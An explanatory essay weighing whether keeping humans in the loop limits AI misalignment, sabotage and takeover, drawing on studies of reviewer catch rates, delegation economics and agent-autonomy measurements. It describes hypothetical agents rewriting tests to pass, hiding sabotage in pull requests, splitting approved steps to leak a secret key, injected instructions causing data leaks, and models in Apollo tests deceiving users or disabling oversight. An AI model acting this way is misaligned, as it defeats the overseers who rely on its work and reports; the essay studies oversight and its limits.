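# Does keeping humans in the loop reduce the risk of AI misalignment and takeover?

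## What keeping a human in the loop means, and which risks it is meant to reduce

A human in the loop is a person who must approve, choose or accept something before an automated system's work takes effect. The idea is older than today's AI, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces it to three traditions: aviation, where the person is there to prevent unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where the person's responses can be used to train the system further. All three traditions apply to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a command line or a web browser.

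AI agents can edit files, move money and send messages, so companies build approval prompts into them, and European law requires human oversight of high-risk AI. Many people are also reassured that humans still set agents' tasks and judge their results. Whether this reliance on people prevents AI from causing a catastrophe, as some believe, depends on what those people actually do, and the usual definition of a human in the loop is vague about that. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) use the phrase as most regulators do, to mean "an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision", but warn that this is misleading because people affect such systems in many other ways.

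### Four jobs for a person

Suppose an online shop's payment system sometimes charges customers twice, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix it.

Somebody has to frame the task by deciding what the AI should work on and what counts as success. The developer might write that the problem is customers being charged twice, that the refund code is off limits, and that the job is done when a particular test passes. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work with their usual agents and found that the developers gave most of their instructions at this stage, covering goals, constraints, success criteria and often an intended approach. At this point the developer sees the customers' complaints and perhaps a draft plan, but no new code. One participant said that a plan never captures everything the developer intends, and that the agent's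 guesses become visible only once the work is finished.

A person can also approve single actions. For example, the agent might pause before restarting the payment service and show the developer the command, perhaps with a line of explanation, to approve or reject. Few agents ask for approval of every action. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which fixed rules block dangerous actions, other rules allow low-risk ones, and a person reviews only the rest. The coding agent Claude Code has settings that range from requiring approval for every dangerous action to having no checks at all.

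When the agent is done, it opens a pull request, a proposed change that waits for review before it joins the main code. Reviewing this finished work differs from approving commands because the developer sees the changed lines, the test results and the agent's summary, but not the commands the agent ran unless they open the log. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers, who talked about this kind of oversight more than any other. How closely they reviewed the work varied greatly. One developer read and approved every line of serious software, while another was content to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype.

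The last job is to stop or reverse what is under way. The developer watches the agent's log and interrupts the agent, or sees double charges rising after the release and restores the old version. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that their developers rarely watched agents in real time, though most of them were handing over small, quick tasks. In the sessions that Park and colleagues observed, some people started another agent while they waited, and one watched YouTube. The shop can refund a double charge, but some harms, such as a leaked card number, cannot be reversed. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls it "notification rather than control" when an agent asks only after it has done something irreversible.

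### In, on and out of the loop

The four jobs describe what a person does, but not whether the AI's work can take effect without that person. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) define a human as in the loop if the process yields no output without their contribution, and on the loop if the process runs by default but they can prevent, change or override the result. If the payment fix waits until the developer merges it, the developer is in the loop. If it goes live after ten minutes unless the developer objects, the developer is on the loop, even though the screen may look much the same. If nobody can intervene, people are out of the loop.

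According to Baum and Laux, a person on the loop may watch the system live, read its logs afterwards, or write the rules beforehand and revise them later. Only someone watching live can stop an action in progress. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) gives an everyday example of delayed review, in which tutors read records of students' conversations with an AI and give feedback on its answers after the students have read them.

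Researchers differ on what counts as having a human in the loop. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the oracle machine, a concept from computability theory, to describe a procedure that can pause and take an answer from outside, in this case from a person. A pause counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different outputs, and the power to halt the machine does not count. A developer who can only accept or refuse an agent's fix answers no real queries, which the paper calls trivial monitoring. A developer who chooses among three fixes at the end answers one real query, which is an endpoint action. A developer who goes back and forth with the agent, with no limit set in advance, is engaged in involved interaction.

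Baum and Laux count compulsory yes-or-no approval as fully in the loop, while Chiodo and colleagues count it as the weakest kind of involvement. For catastrophic risk, compulsory approval seems the better threshold for being in the loop, since a veto alone is enough to keep a harmful change out. But Chiodo and colleagues are right that a person with only a veto can accept or reject the AI's proposed fix but can't contribute to its content.

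Someone who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judgment, is in the loop but provides no oversight, as Baum and Laux stress. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives four conditions for effective oversight, each of which can fail separately in the payment example. The developer needs causal power (a refusal really keeps the change out), epistemic access (enough knowledge of payments, and of this change, to recognise the danger), self-control (including the ability to stay attentive) and fitting intentions (wanting to prevent harm, not merely to close the ticket).

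An outside observer can't easily tell whether these conditions hold. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people who worked with an agent on code containing a planted defect. They inspected the code, ran tests and sent follow-up prompts, but none of this activity by itself showed that they had examined the assumption that correctness depended on. One participant ran the available checks, saw them pass and concluded that the solution was right.

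Some developers use a second AI as the reviewer. In 102 Reddit discussion threads, Park and colleagues found developers who have one agent write the code and another criticise it, repeating the cycle until the critic finds no more problems. The critic may well be more careful than a tired developer, but if the payment fix then goes live without a person acting, no human is in the loop. A person who reads the critic's report the next morning is on the loop, with a delay. If the developer must sign off before the merge but reads only the report, they are formally in the loop but are judging the report instead of the code. The report will omit any flaw the critic missed or concealed, so the protection depends on the critic's competence and alignment.

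### Misalignment, sabotage and takeover

The main worries here are misalignment and sabotage, rather than ordinary error. If the agent misreads the code and the double charges continue, that is an ordinary error, which an agent with exactly the right aims would sometimes make too. Misalignment means that an AI pursues something other than what its developers and users intend. For example, an agent whose training rewarded passing tests might rewrite the test until it passes and leave customers paying twice. Sabotage means deliberately doing damage in a way that looks like honest work or an honest mistake. For example, the agent might fix the double charge but, in the same pull request, weaken the check on who may issue refunds, in a way that a colleague would blame on haste.

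Takeover means that AI systems gain power over human affairs that people cannot take back. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the usual explanation of how misalignment could lead to takeover: many AI systems will act towards goals, and if those goals conflict with human interests, the systems may prefer a world they fully control. In a sudden takeover, which *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) treats as the conventional account, AI systems seize control. In a gradual takeover, often called gradual disempowerment, people lose influence through many separate decisions to hand work and choices to AI.

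*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a related distinction from the International AI Safety Report. Loss of control is active when AI systems circumvent or oppose oversight. It is passive when people delegate important decisions, out of trust or under competitive pressure, until the decisions become too complex or opaque to oversee. To prevent active loss of control, a reviewer has to spot and refuse bad actions. In passive loss of control, each handover may look reasonable, so people may approve them all.

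A loss of power to AI counts as takeover only if people cannot take the power back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves permanent disempowerment for cases where people have lost their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. A shop that can no longer maintain its payment system without agents is dependent on them, which is a weakness and may be a step towards takeover, but is not takeover itself.

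### Two effects of review, and two measures

A reviewer might change what the AI tends to do. Developers train later versions of the agent on people's ratings and approvals, so that those versions do more of what reviewers accepted and less of what they refused. A reviewer might also limit the harm when the AI does wrong. For example, if the developer refuses the pull request, the weakened refund check never goes live. An agent's interface can serve both purposes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends an interface that holds high-risk actions until the user approves them and collects thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings for later training.

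Either effect can occur without the other. A refusal that never reaches the training data protects the shop but does not change the AI. A bad rating a week later may improve the next model, but it does not recover the money. Mitchell and colleagues argue that careless review could make the AI worse. If developers count a tired reviewer's quick approvals as successes, training may favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, and an agent that can predict what the reviewer will not inspect could misbehave only there. They describe this feedback loop as a possibility and have not measured it.

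How far review limits harm comes down to two numbers. Coverage is the share of AI actions or outputs that a person examines at all. The catch rate is the share of harmful or faulty items that a reviewer rejects, among those the reviewer sees. Together they give

share of harmful items stopped = share of harmful items that reach a person × catch rate.

The first factor on the right is coverage of the harmful items, which can differ greatly from overall coverage. In the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a model screened 18 actions by an agent, allowed 8 and passed 10 to a person, so overall coverage was 56%. But those 10 included all 7 actions that went beyond the assigned task, so coverage of the overreaching actions was 100%. If the model had picked 10 actions at random, about 4 of the 7 would have reached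 a person. At a catch rate of 60%, for example, the person would stop 60% of the overreaching actions with the model's selection, but only about a third with random selection. Selective review can therefore catch more overreach with the same number of human reviews, provided the selection is reliable.

### Two hard cases

For Baum and Laux, whether a human is in the loop depends on which decision is at issue. A driver can be in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the choice of route. Suppose the developer approves the agent's plan but none of its steps. The plan is a good one, which is to make the system check whether a charge has already gone through before it tries again, and then to run the tests. But the agent runs the tests against the live database instead of a copy, and real customers are charged for test orders. By Baum and Laux's reasoning, the developer is in the loop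 for the plan but not for the steps, where coverage is zero. If the code change itself must wait for a merge, the developer is also in the loop for the finished work, but only after the customers have been charged.

People who review an agent's plan tend to overrate it. Several of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done, and checked it instead of the code because checking the code took much longer. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people used agents for everyday tasks such as booking flights, and users easily misplaced their trust in plans that merely seemed plausible.

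In the reverse arrangement, the developer approves every step but cannot see how the steps fit together. The agent asks to copy a settings file, then to add some lines to a log, then to send the log to the shop's usual monitoring company. Each request is ordinary, but together they send the payment system's secret key outside the shop. The developer is in the loop throughout, with 100% coverage, but lacks what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access.

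Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested reviewers on requests of this sort in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In their leading example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note cause the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor, who is an approved recipient. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, with one of four displays.

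| What the reviewer saw | Catch rate | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instructions and a full log in time order as well | 67.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, linked into one statement of the combined effect | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

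The harmless requests matter because a reviewer who refused everything would catch every unsafe request but be useless. The better-informed reviewers refused slightly more of the harmless requests and far more of the unsafe ones. Most of the gain came from extra information. The estimated further gain from linking the facts was 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening, so linking may have had no effect. The volunteers were recruited through social media and had no stake in the outcome, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how a professional would perform when reviewing a real payment system. A third of the unsafe requests were recognisable from the request alone. Among those that required the history, reviewers with the linked display still approved 22 of 80. When the violation arose from a dependency across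 several steps, they approved 7 of 30, the same number as reviewers who had only the log.

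## The argument that AI's need for human judgment rules out catastrophe

In August 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that the "Doomer narratives were wrong", partly because AI models still needed so much human help. In the post, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces in full, he said models were "still at zero in terms of setting their own objective function". He added that people had to supply context, prompt heavily, verify the output and repeat the process before a business got much value from the models.

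Sacks used this observation mainly to argue that fears of mass job loss were overblown, and Fortune (2025) reported it that way. His case against a runaway AI relied more on several companies having models of similar strength, and he acknowledged that things could change. Other people take the observation further and reason that if an AI can't choose its own goals or tell whether its work is any good, it can't do anything catastrophic without human help.

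Spelled out, this argument has five premises:

1. Valuable AI work needs people to frame it and judge it.
2. The need will last, and organisations will keep meeting it.
3. People review the work that matters.
4. Reviewers notice what is dangerous.
5. Noticing is enough to stop it.

Sacks's remarks support premise 1, and perhaps premise 2 for the time being. They don't support premise 4, because checking that work is valuable is different from checking that it is safe. In the earlier online shop example, a developer could confirm that the double charges have stopped, which is what the business cares about, and still miss the weakened refund check in the same pull request.

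To rule out catastrophe, all five premises must hold, with no exception that could prove disastrous. Even if reviewers read everything and spot every danger, the dangerous work can still go ahead if a manager can overrule them. Nor does reviewers' skill help if they never see the work. Premise 1 is slightly different because it explains why the reviewers will stay. A law could also keep them there by requiring a signature that the AI's work doesn't otherwise need, but then the protection would come from regulation, not from AI's dependence on people.

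Much less is needed to show that human review reduces the risk. Some dangerous work has to reach a person who sometimes notices the danger and stops it. Review also must not make people so confident that they give AI more access than they otherwise would. A bank that gives an agent access to its payment system because a person approves everything it does may be less safe than a bank with no reviewers whose agent can only access test data.

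### How the premises combine

Premises 3, 4 and 5 can each hold to a degree, so they can be written as rates. A rejection still has to take effect, so premise 5 adds a factor to the earlier formula for the share of harmful items that review stops, called protection here:

protection = coverage of harmful items × catch rate × chance that a catch is acted on

Suppose an agent maintains the control software of a water company, and in one year it proposes 20 changes that could damage the supply. Engineers read 12 of them, so coverage is 60%. They reject 9 of those 12, a catch rate of 75%. But managers with a deadline release 3 of the 9 anyway, so two thirds of the rejections stand. Review stops 6 of the 20 changes, or 30%, and the other 14 go live.

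Better reviewers alone wouldn't help much. With a perfect catch rate, the engineers would reject all 12 changes they read, but the managers would still release a third of those, so review would stop 8 changes instead of 6. If the engineers instead read all 20 changes as carefully as they now read 12, review would stop 10.

Even very high rates would not rule out harm. If coverage, catch rate and action were all 99%, review would stop about 97% of harmful changes. If the outcome for each change were independent of the others, the chance of stopping all 20 would be about 55%.

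How bad that is depends on how much harm one missed change can do. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critique of some of the defenders discussed below, argues that a model need not be error-prone to be dangerous: "It could only take one case." If any one of the 20 changes could poison a city, then 97% is not enough. In other situations a single catch is enough, provided the engineers recognise the first change they reject as an attack rather than a bug, and the harm is slow enough to undo. The company can then shut the agent down, review everything it did and remove the other changes before they do harm.

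### Lee's argument from delegation

The journalist Timothy B. Lee defends human control in *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* (Understanding AI, 2025) by comparing AI agents to employees. Any employee may pursue their own ends at the employer's expense, and employers have long had ways of dealing with this. Lee thinks many of these methods will work on AI agents, and that some will work better on agents than on people.

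Limiting access is one way to control an AI agent without watching its every step. Employers already do this with people, giving a new employee a key to their own office but not to everyone else's. They can't be too strict, because people do many different things in a week and nobody can foresee everything they will need. But a company can start a fresh copy of an agent for each task and confine it to a virtual machine holding only what that task requires. Somebody then checks the finished result and, if it is no good, deletes the copy and tries again.

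The other main method is to have somebody write a proposal and others review it before anyone carries it out. Companies do this before building factories, and medical researchers do it before starting clinical trials. Software companies add automatic tests, a record that lets them undo any change, and staged releases, in which perhaps one percent of users get the new version first.

Lee thinks human review will be fast enough to keep, because carrying out a plan mostly happens at the speed of the physical world. If an AI designs a factory in five minutes and the builders need a year, a month of review adds relatively little time. However, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, with several colleagues, have warned that competition might force organisations to cut back on human checking. Lee also expects review to remain useful as AI becomes cleverer, because a chief executive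 who sees the blueprint may realise she left an important goal out of her instructions, and a contractor may know something the designer didn't.

This is a good reason to expect that people will keep framing and judging AI's work, as premises 1 and 2 require. It gives less support to premise 4, because the chief executive knows better than the AI what she wants but has no such advantage in spotting a flaw that somebody has hidden in the blueprint.

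Lee admits that approving an agent's actions one by one has limits. When Claude Code asked him to approve commands, he "often didn't understand what the agent wanted to do or why". The requests soon annoyed him, and he gave the agent blanket permission to run many common commands. He also accepts that some organisations will supervise their agents badly and that agents will cause harm. But he denies that delegation puts people on a slippery slope to an AI takeover.

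He takes a similar view of scheming, meaning an AI's covert pursuit of its own goals. He discusses tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which several leading models deceived their users or tried to disable oversight after the researchers gave them conflicting goals. He doesn't dismiss the results, but he notes that the study did not find such deception to be common in real use. He compares a scheming agent to a self-interested executive and says organisations already have ways to limit the damage such people do.

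But Lee doesn't "really believe in fast takeoffs or superintelligence", so he leaves out the case that worries many people most, in which one AI rapidly improves itself until it is more powerful than all of humanity. A reader commented on the essay that a sandbox won't hold an AI that can hack its way out, and that requiring human approval won't protect against an AI that can talk people into approving. Lee's argument is much more convincing for agents that are no better than their supervisors at hacking and persuasion.

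### Narayanan and Kapoor on control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that capability need not turn into power. Many safety researchers hope to give very powerful systems the right goals, while Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent capable systems from gaining that much power.

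They give human-in-the-loop control only a "very limited" role in this. They use the term narrowly, for a system in which a person must review and approve every decision or action, and they expect that either the person will approve decisions without properly reviewing them or the system will lose out to a less safe rival. They put more trust in methods that need a person only some of the time. Auditors can test a system before release and periodically afterwards. Monitoring can alert a person when the system behaves unexpectedly, and circuit breakers can halt it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold. Designers can also make an agent's actions reversible.

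Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of controlling AI and specifying what it should do. They compare this with factories, where much of the work has moved from manual labour to watching, programming and maintaining machines. They think regulation would help, but that market forces will drive most of the change, because "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense".

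Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to trust AI with consequential decisions only after it has done well on lesser ones. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it run anything important. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI already has access to consequential decisions, for example in the US armed forces. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis.

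A trial period catches an AI that misunderstands its instructions, but it may miss one that understands them and behaves well until it has more power. The second case matters most for takeover. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". They argue that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

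Their optimism depends on how capable AI becomes. In the original essay, they call control "much more tractable" if AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people assisted by AI. In the guide, they concede that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves recursively, each building a better successor.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects to this condition. If AI alone is compared with people using AI, every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in people, so AI can hardly outperform them. In chess, for example, teams of a human and a computer were once thought stronger than any computer, but by about 2013 the human had nothing to add. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to speed, which they think matters in few other fields. The critique responds that AI has also gone beyond what people had managed in protein structure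 prediction and theorem proving, where speed was not what held people back.

Chess is a worrying precedent for premise 4 in particular. A player who cannot improve on the computer's choice of move can still refuse to play it, but has no good way to tell which moves to refuse.

### Deciding, executing and delivering

In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul published by AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan developed the idea that control will become most of the job. He divides software work into three layers: deciding what to build, executing it by writing and debugging code, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and understanding the code well enough to be accountable for it. AI is compressing execution, but this was only about a third of the work to begin with, and Narayanan thinks the other two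 layers may even be growing.

He compares the future knowledge worker to a crane operator, who does none of the lifting but remains in control. He also expects effort to shift from building AI systems to evaluating them, because AI is best at tasks whose results are easy to verify.

If he is right, people will frame the work beforehand and judge it afterwards. This strongly supports premises 1 and 2, but the hours people spend on delivery don't measure how many dangers they catch. The crane comparison also leaves out the problem of misalignment, since a crane has no aims of its own that could conflict with the operator's.

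Narayanan hopes for a future in which people keep control over how AI is deployed, but he says that "this is not guaranteed". He warns of a "black-box temptation" to give an agent a prompt and let it do everything, which he thinks would lead people to give up control little by little. He also describes a "dependence spiral", in which people use AI for things they haven't mastered and lose what little skill they had. He calls automated peer review a trap because it would let AI systems steer the direction of research.

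Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, concedes more about AI's abilities than Lee or Narayanan does. In Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), he expects AI systems to become "far more intelligent than we are", but he denies that people must therefore hand control to AI, a government or a single careful company. He argues that people, institutions and legislators can choose how much efficiency to give up for safety and freedom.

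Barak attributes the survival of the United States to checks and balances rather than the virtue of its presidents, and he wants checks and balances for AI too. He argues that no one, including the AI itself, should have a monopoly on intelligence. He would train guardrails into models, but he doesn't think a model's good character can replace the democratic process.

None of this relies on AI needing people. Barak worries that the "default path" could be for power to concentrate in a few organisations or in AI itself. He thinks people can make premise 2 true if they decide to, but he doesn't predict that they will.

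### The owner and the accountant

Suppose the owner of a small building firm can't keep accounts, so she hires an accountant. The accountant needs her signature to pay any bill, so they depend on each other and every payment goes through her.

The accountant invents a supplier and puts its invoices in the pile. The owner knows a lot about building but little about her ledger, and everything she knows about this supplier comes from the accountant, so she signs. The accountant needed her signature, and no money would have left the firm if she had refused, but she had no reason to. Premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 hold in this story, and the fraud succeeds because premise 4 fails.

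*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gives economists a standard way to describe the owner's position. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a superior finds out which option is best for her with probability *E*, and her subordinate learns about the options with probability *e*. She chooses for herself when she knows enough. When only he is informed, she approves what he suggests, so he effectively decides in a share (1 − *E*)*e* of cases. If the owner successfully investigates one payment in five and the accountant knows the facts of nine in ten, he controls 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the decisions, although she signs every one.

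Signing without understanding can be quite rational. Leaving aside the cost of her own effort, the owner's expected gain in the model is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

where *B* is what she gains from the option she would choose herself, and *α* is the fraction of that gain she can expect from the option the accountant prefers. If *α* is 0.7, her total is about 0.70*B*. If she refused everything she hadn't understood, she would get only 0.20*B*. Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency make superiors rely on their subordinates even more.

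All of this assumes that *α* is above zero, meaning that the subordinate's favourite option does the superior some good on average. That seems a fair assumption for most employees. For an AI set on sabotage, *α* could be negative, and then the owner would do better to refuse whatever she didn't understand. But she can't observe *α*. She can judge only from past results, and an AI waiting for a chance to sabotage her may have the same record as an honest one until it acts.

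The sociologist Max Weber made a more general version of this point in the early twentieth century, arguing that if being indispensable gave people power, slaves would have held power in economies that ran on slave labour. In *Bureaucracy*, Weber also describes the political master as a "dilettante facing the expert". When Frederick the Great issued decrees to abolish serfdom, his officials treated them as the passing ideas of an amateur and ignored them.

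By Weber's reasoning, being needed doesn't by itself give people control over AI, or AI control over people. Control also depends on how easily each side can replace the other. Weber thought that monarchs were stronger when plenty of candidates were waiting for their officials' jobs, and a company that can easily switch to another developer's model has a similar advantage.

### Several safeguards instead of one reader

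Lee, Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a sensible owner has safeguards beyond her own reading of the invoices. She has the bank send its statements straight to her, has someone other than the accountant add new suppliers, and pays an outside auditor to check the books.

A fraud in Dixon, Illinois, lends this reply some support. According to a case study by Auburn University, Rita Crundwell, a trusted city official, stole more than $53 million over the years. A colleague in a hurry asked the bank for all the accounts in the city's name and found one she had never heard of, with spending on horses and jewellery. She told the mayor, who went to the FBI, and Crundwell kept stealing for another five months while they built the case. The discovery depended on the colleague getting information directly from the bank instead of through Crundwell.

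People other than appointed checkers often uncover fraud. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a study of 2,402 cases by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, found that tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, and that a typical fraud had run for 12 months before it was detected. It also found that anti-fraud controls were associated with lower losses and quicker detection, though organisations with good controls may also differ from others in ways that reduce fraud. The study covers only frauds that somebody discovered, so it can't show what share of all frauds are caught.

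Several imperfect safeguards can together stop most harmful changes. Suppose the water company's human review stops 30% of harmful changes, limits on the agent's access would stop 50%, and staged release would stop 60%. If the safeguards fail independently, 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 14% of harmful changes would get past all three. About 3 of the 20 harmful changes would get through, instead of the 14 that get past human review alone.

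The result is much worse if the safeguards tend to miss the same things. At worst, every change that gets past staged release also gets past the other two, so 8 of the 20 do harm. Ordinary bugs don't tend to evade every safeguard at once, but a capable saboteur would look for changes that do.

The comparison with human employees is also weakest here. The colleague in Dixon had her own interests and conscience. If copies of one model write the changes, test them and summarise them for the engineers, they may all have the same flaw or aim. Weber describes rulers who kept "one expert in check by others", which works only if the experts don't side with each other. Adding human overseers can also backfire. In Aghion and Tirole's model, each superior has less reason to step in when several share the benefit of doing so.

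If several safeguards are in place, the defenders have a good case that human control reduces the risk, but it is no longer the argument that Sacks's remarks inspired. A bank statement or a locked sandbox protects people whether or not AI needs their judgment. Even if AI does need their judgment, somebody still has to build, fund and maintain those safeguards.

They also have to work in time. Dixon still had its courts, its police and the power to dismiss the official when her colleague found the account, so even a very late discovery ended the theft. A takeover would remove such means of correction, so a discovery a year later would be of little use.

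## Does AI work still need people to frame and judge it?

A hospital might keep a doctor in charge of diagnosis because its software would misdiagnose more patients without her, because the law requires a licensed person to answer for the diagnosis, or because people believe a human should make such decisions. These needs are technical, legal and moral, and better AI affects each differently.

In August 2025, Sacks described a technical need for people in AI work. He wrote that businesses got little value from models unless people supplied context and checked the output. In late 2026 that is still true of much valuable work, but of a smaller share than when he wrote, and the need varies greatly from task to task.

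### Work that a machine can check

People can most easily leave judging to a machine when success has an exact definition. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. People can then know the proof is valid without understanding it, though someone should still check that the formal statement matches the question mathematicians were asking. A software test suite gives a weaker guarantee because it covers only the cases its writers thought of.

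AI does especially well when people set the goal and the measure of success in advance. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. People still choose the task and the checks, but they don't have to judge each attempt.

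Results written in ordinary prose are harder to check than formal proofs. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. A proof checker would reject a formal proof with such an error, but in a manuscript a careful reader, who could be another AI, has to find it.

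Other work has no exact standard to check against. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a field report on how OpenAI and academic partners used agents to update and speed up ageing scientific programs. Much of the work shifted from writing code to verifying results, since a program can pass its tests and still get the science wrong. Questions of value are harder still. In the online shop example, a test can show whether the system charges a customer twice, but not whether the shop should refund doubtful charges first and investigate later.

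AI now does some of the work that requires judgment. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed code changes before they merge. Anthropic looked back at bugs that people had missed and that later caused incidents on claude.ai, and found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of those bugs before release.

How hard people find a task is a poor guide to whether AI needs help with it. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes models as "jagged" because they perform like experts on many challenging tasks but fail at others that most people find simple.

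### How much agents finish without help

AI companies have begun to measure how often their researchers have to step in when AI agents do the work. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, without human intervention, the company's agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

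The rates differed even more between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when they wrote the code that runs models for users. Whether a machine can check the work doesn't fully explain this gap, since engineers can test and time that code.

These figures cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give the agents. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI cautioned that the researchers may have changed what they assigned, so the increase could reflect better delegation as well as better agents. A person also framed each task before the agent began, so an agent that finishes 46% of its assignments unaided might still be unable to choose a worthwhile task.

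OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an earlier report in the same series, is more informative about what people contributed. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Some of these tasks might have succeeded anyway, but the figure suggests that people often rescued or redirected long tasks. People also set the research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning made up very little of the text that agents produced, but this is weak evidence about who plans, because changing a project's direction may take only a sentence.

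*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development". Its researchers seem less sure that this will last. In interviews for the November report, they criticised the agents' research judgment and said that people had come up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed. But they also said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. The Rundown AI quotes one researcher as having "no confidence" that their edge in ideas would last.

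Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces a different measure, which grades research and development work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* that by August 2026 Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. None of the work was fully autonomous. Claude counted as leading a task when it did most of it from a high-level instruction while people supervised.

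Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude both investigated how the tasks were done and graded them, so an error in its judgment could affect the whole index. The index also doesn't show whether the supervised work would have failed without a supervisor.

Some tasks already need very little framing. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag that was causing the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two or three days. According to a Claude judge, Claude succeeded without correction on 76% of its most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from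 six months before.

### Reliability has improved less than accuracy

An agent that usually succeeds may still need a person if nobody can predict when it will fail. In his Seoul keynote, published by AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan points out that a score of 70% can describe two different agents. One always succeeds on 70% of the tasks and always fails on the rest, so a company can let it work alone on the tasks it can do. The other has a 30% chance of failing on any task, so somebody has to check everything.

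Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a study that Narayanan co-wrote, measure this difference by running each task several times and calculating

consistency = average over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. If *p* is always 1 or 0, consistency is 1. If *p* is 0.7 for every task, consistency is (1.4 − 1)² = 0.16, although the average accuracy is the same.

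The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 general-assistant tasks, which required web browsing and file handling, and 26 airline customer-service tasks. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail, changed data formats and asked the models how confident they were in their results.

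Accuracy rose dramatically over the two years, but Narayanan puts the gain in overall reliability at only five to ten percentage points. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely on the general-assistant tasks. Agents often failed at tasks they had shown they could do, and many still did worse when the same request was reworded.

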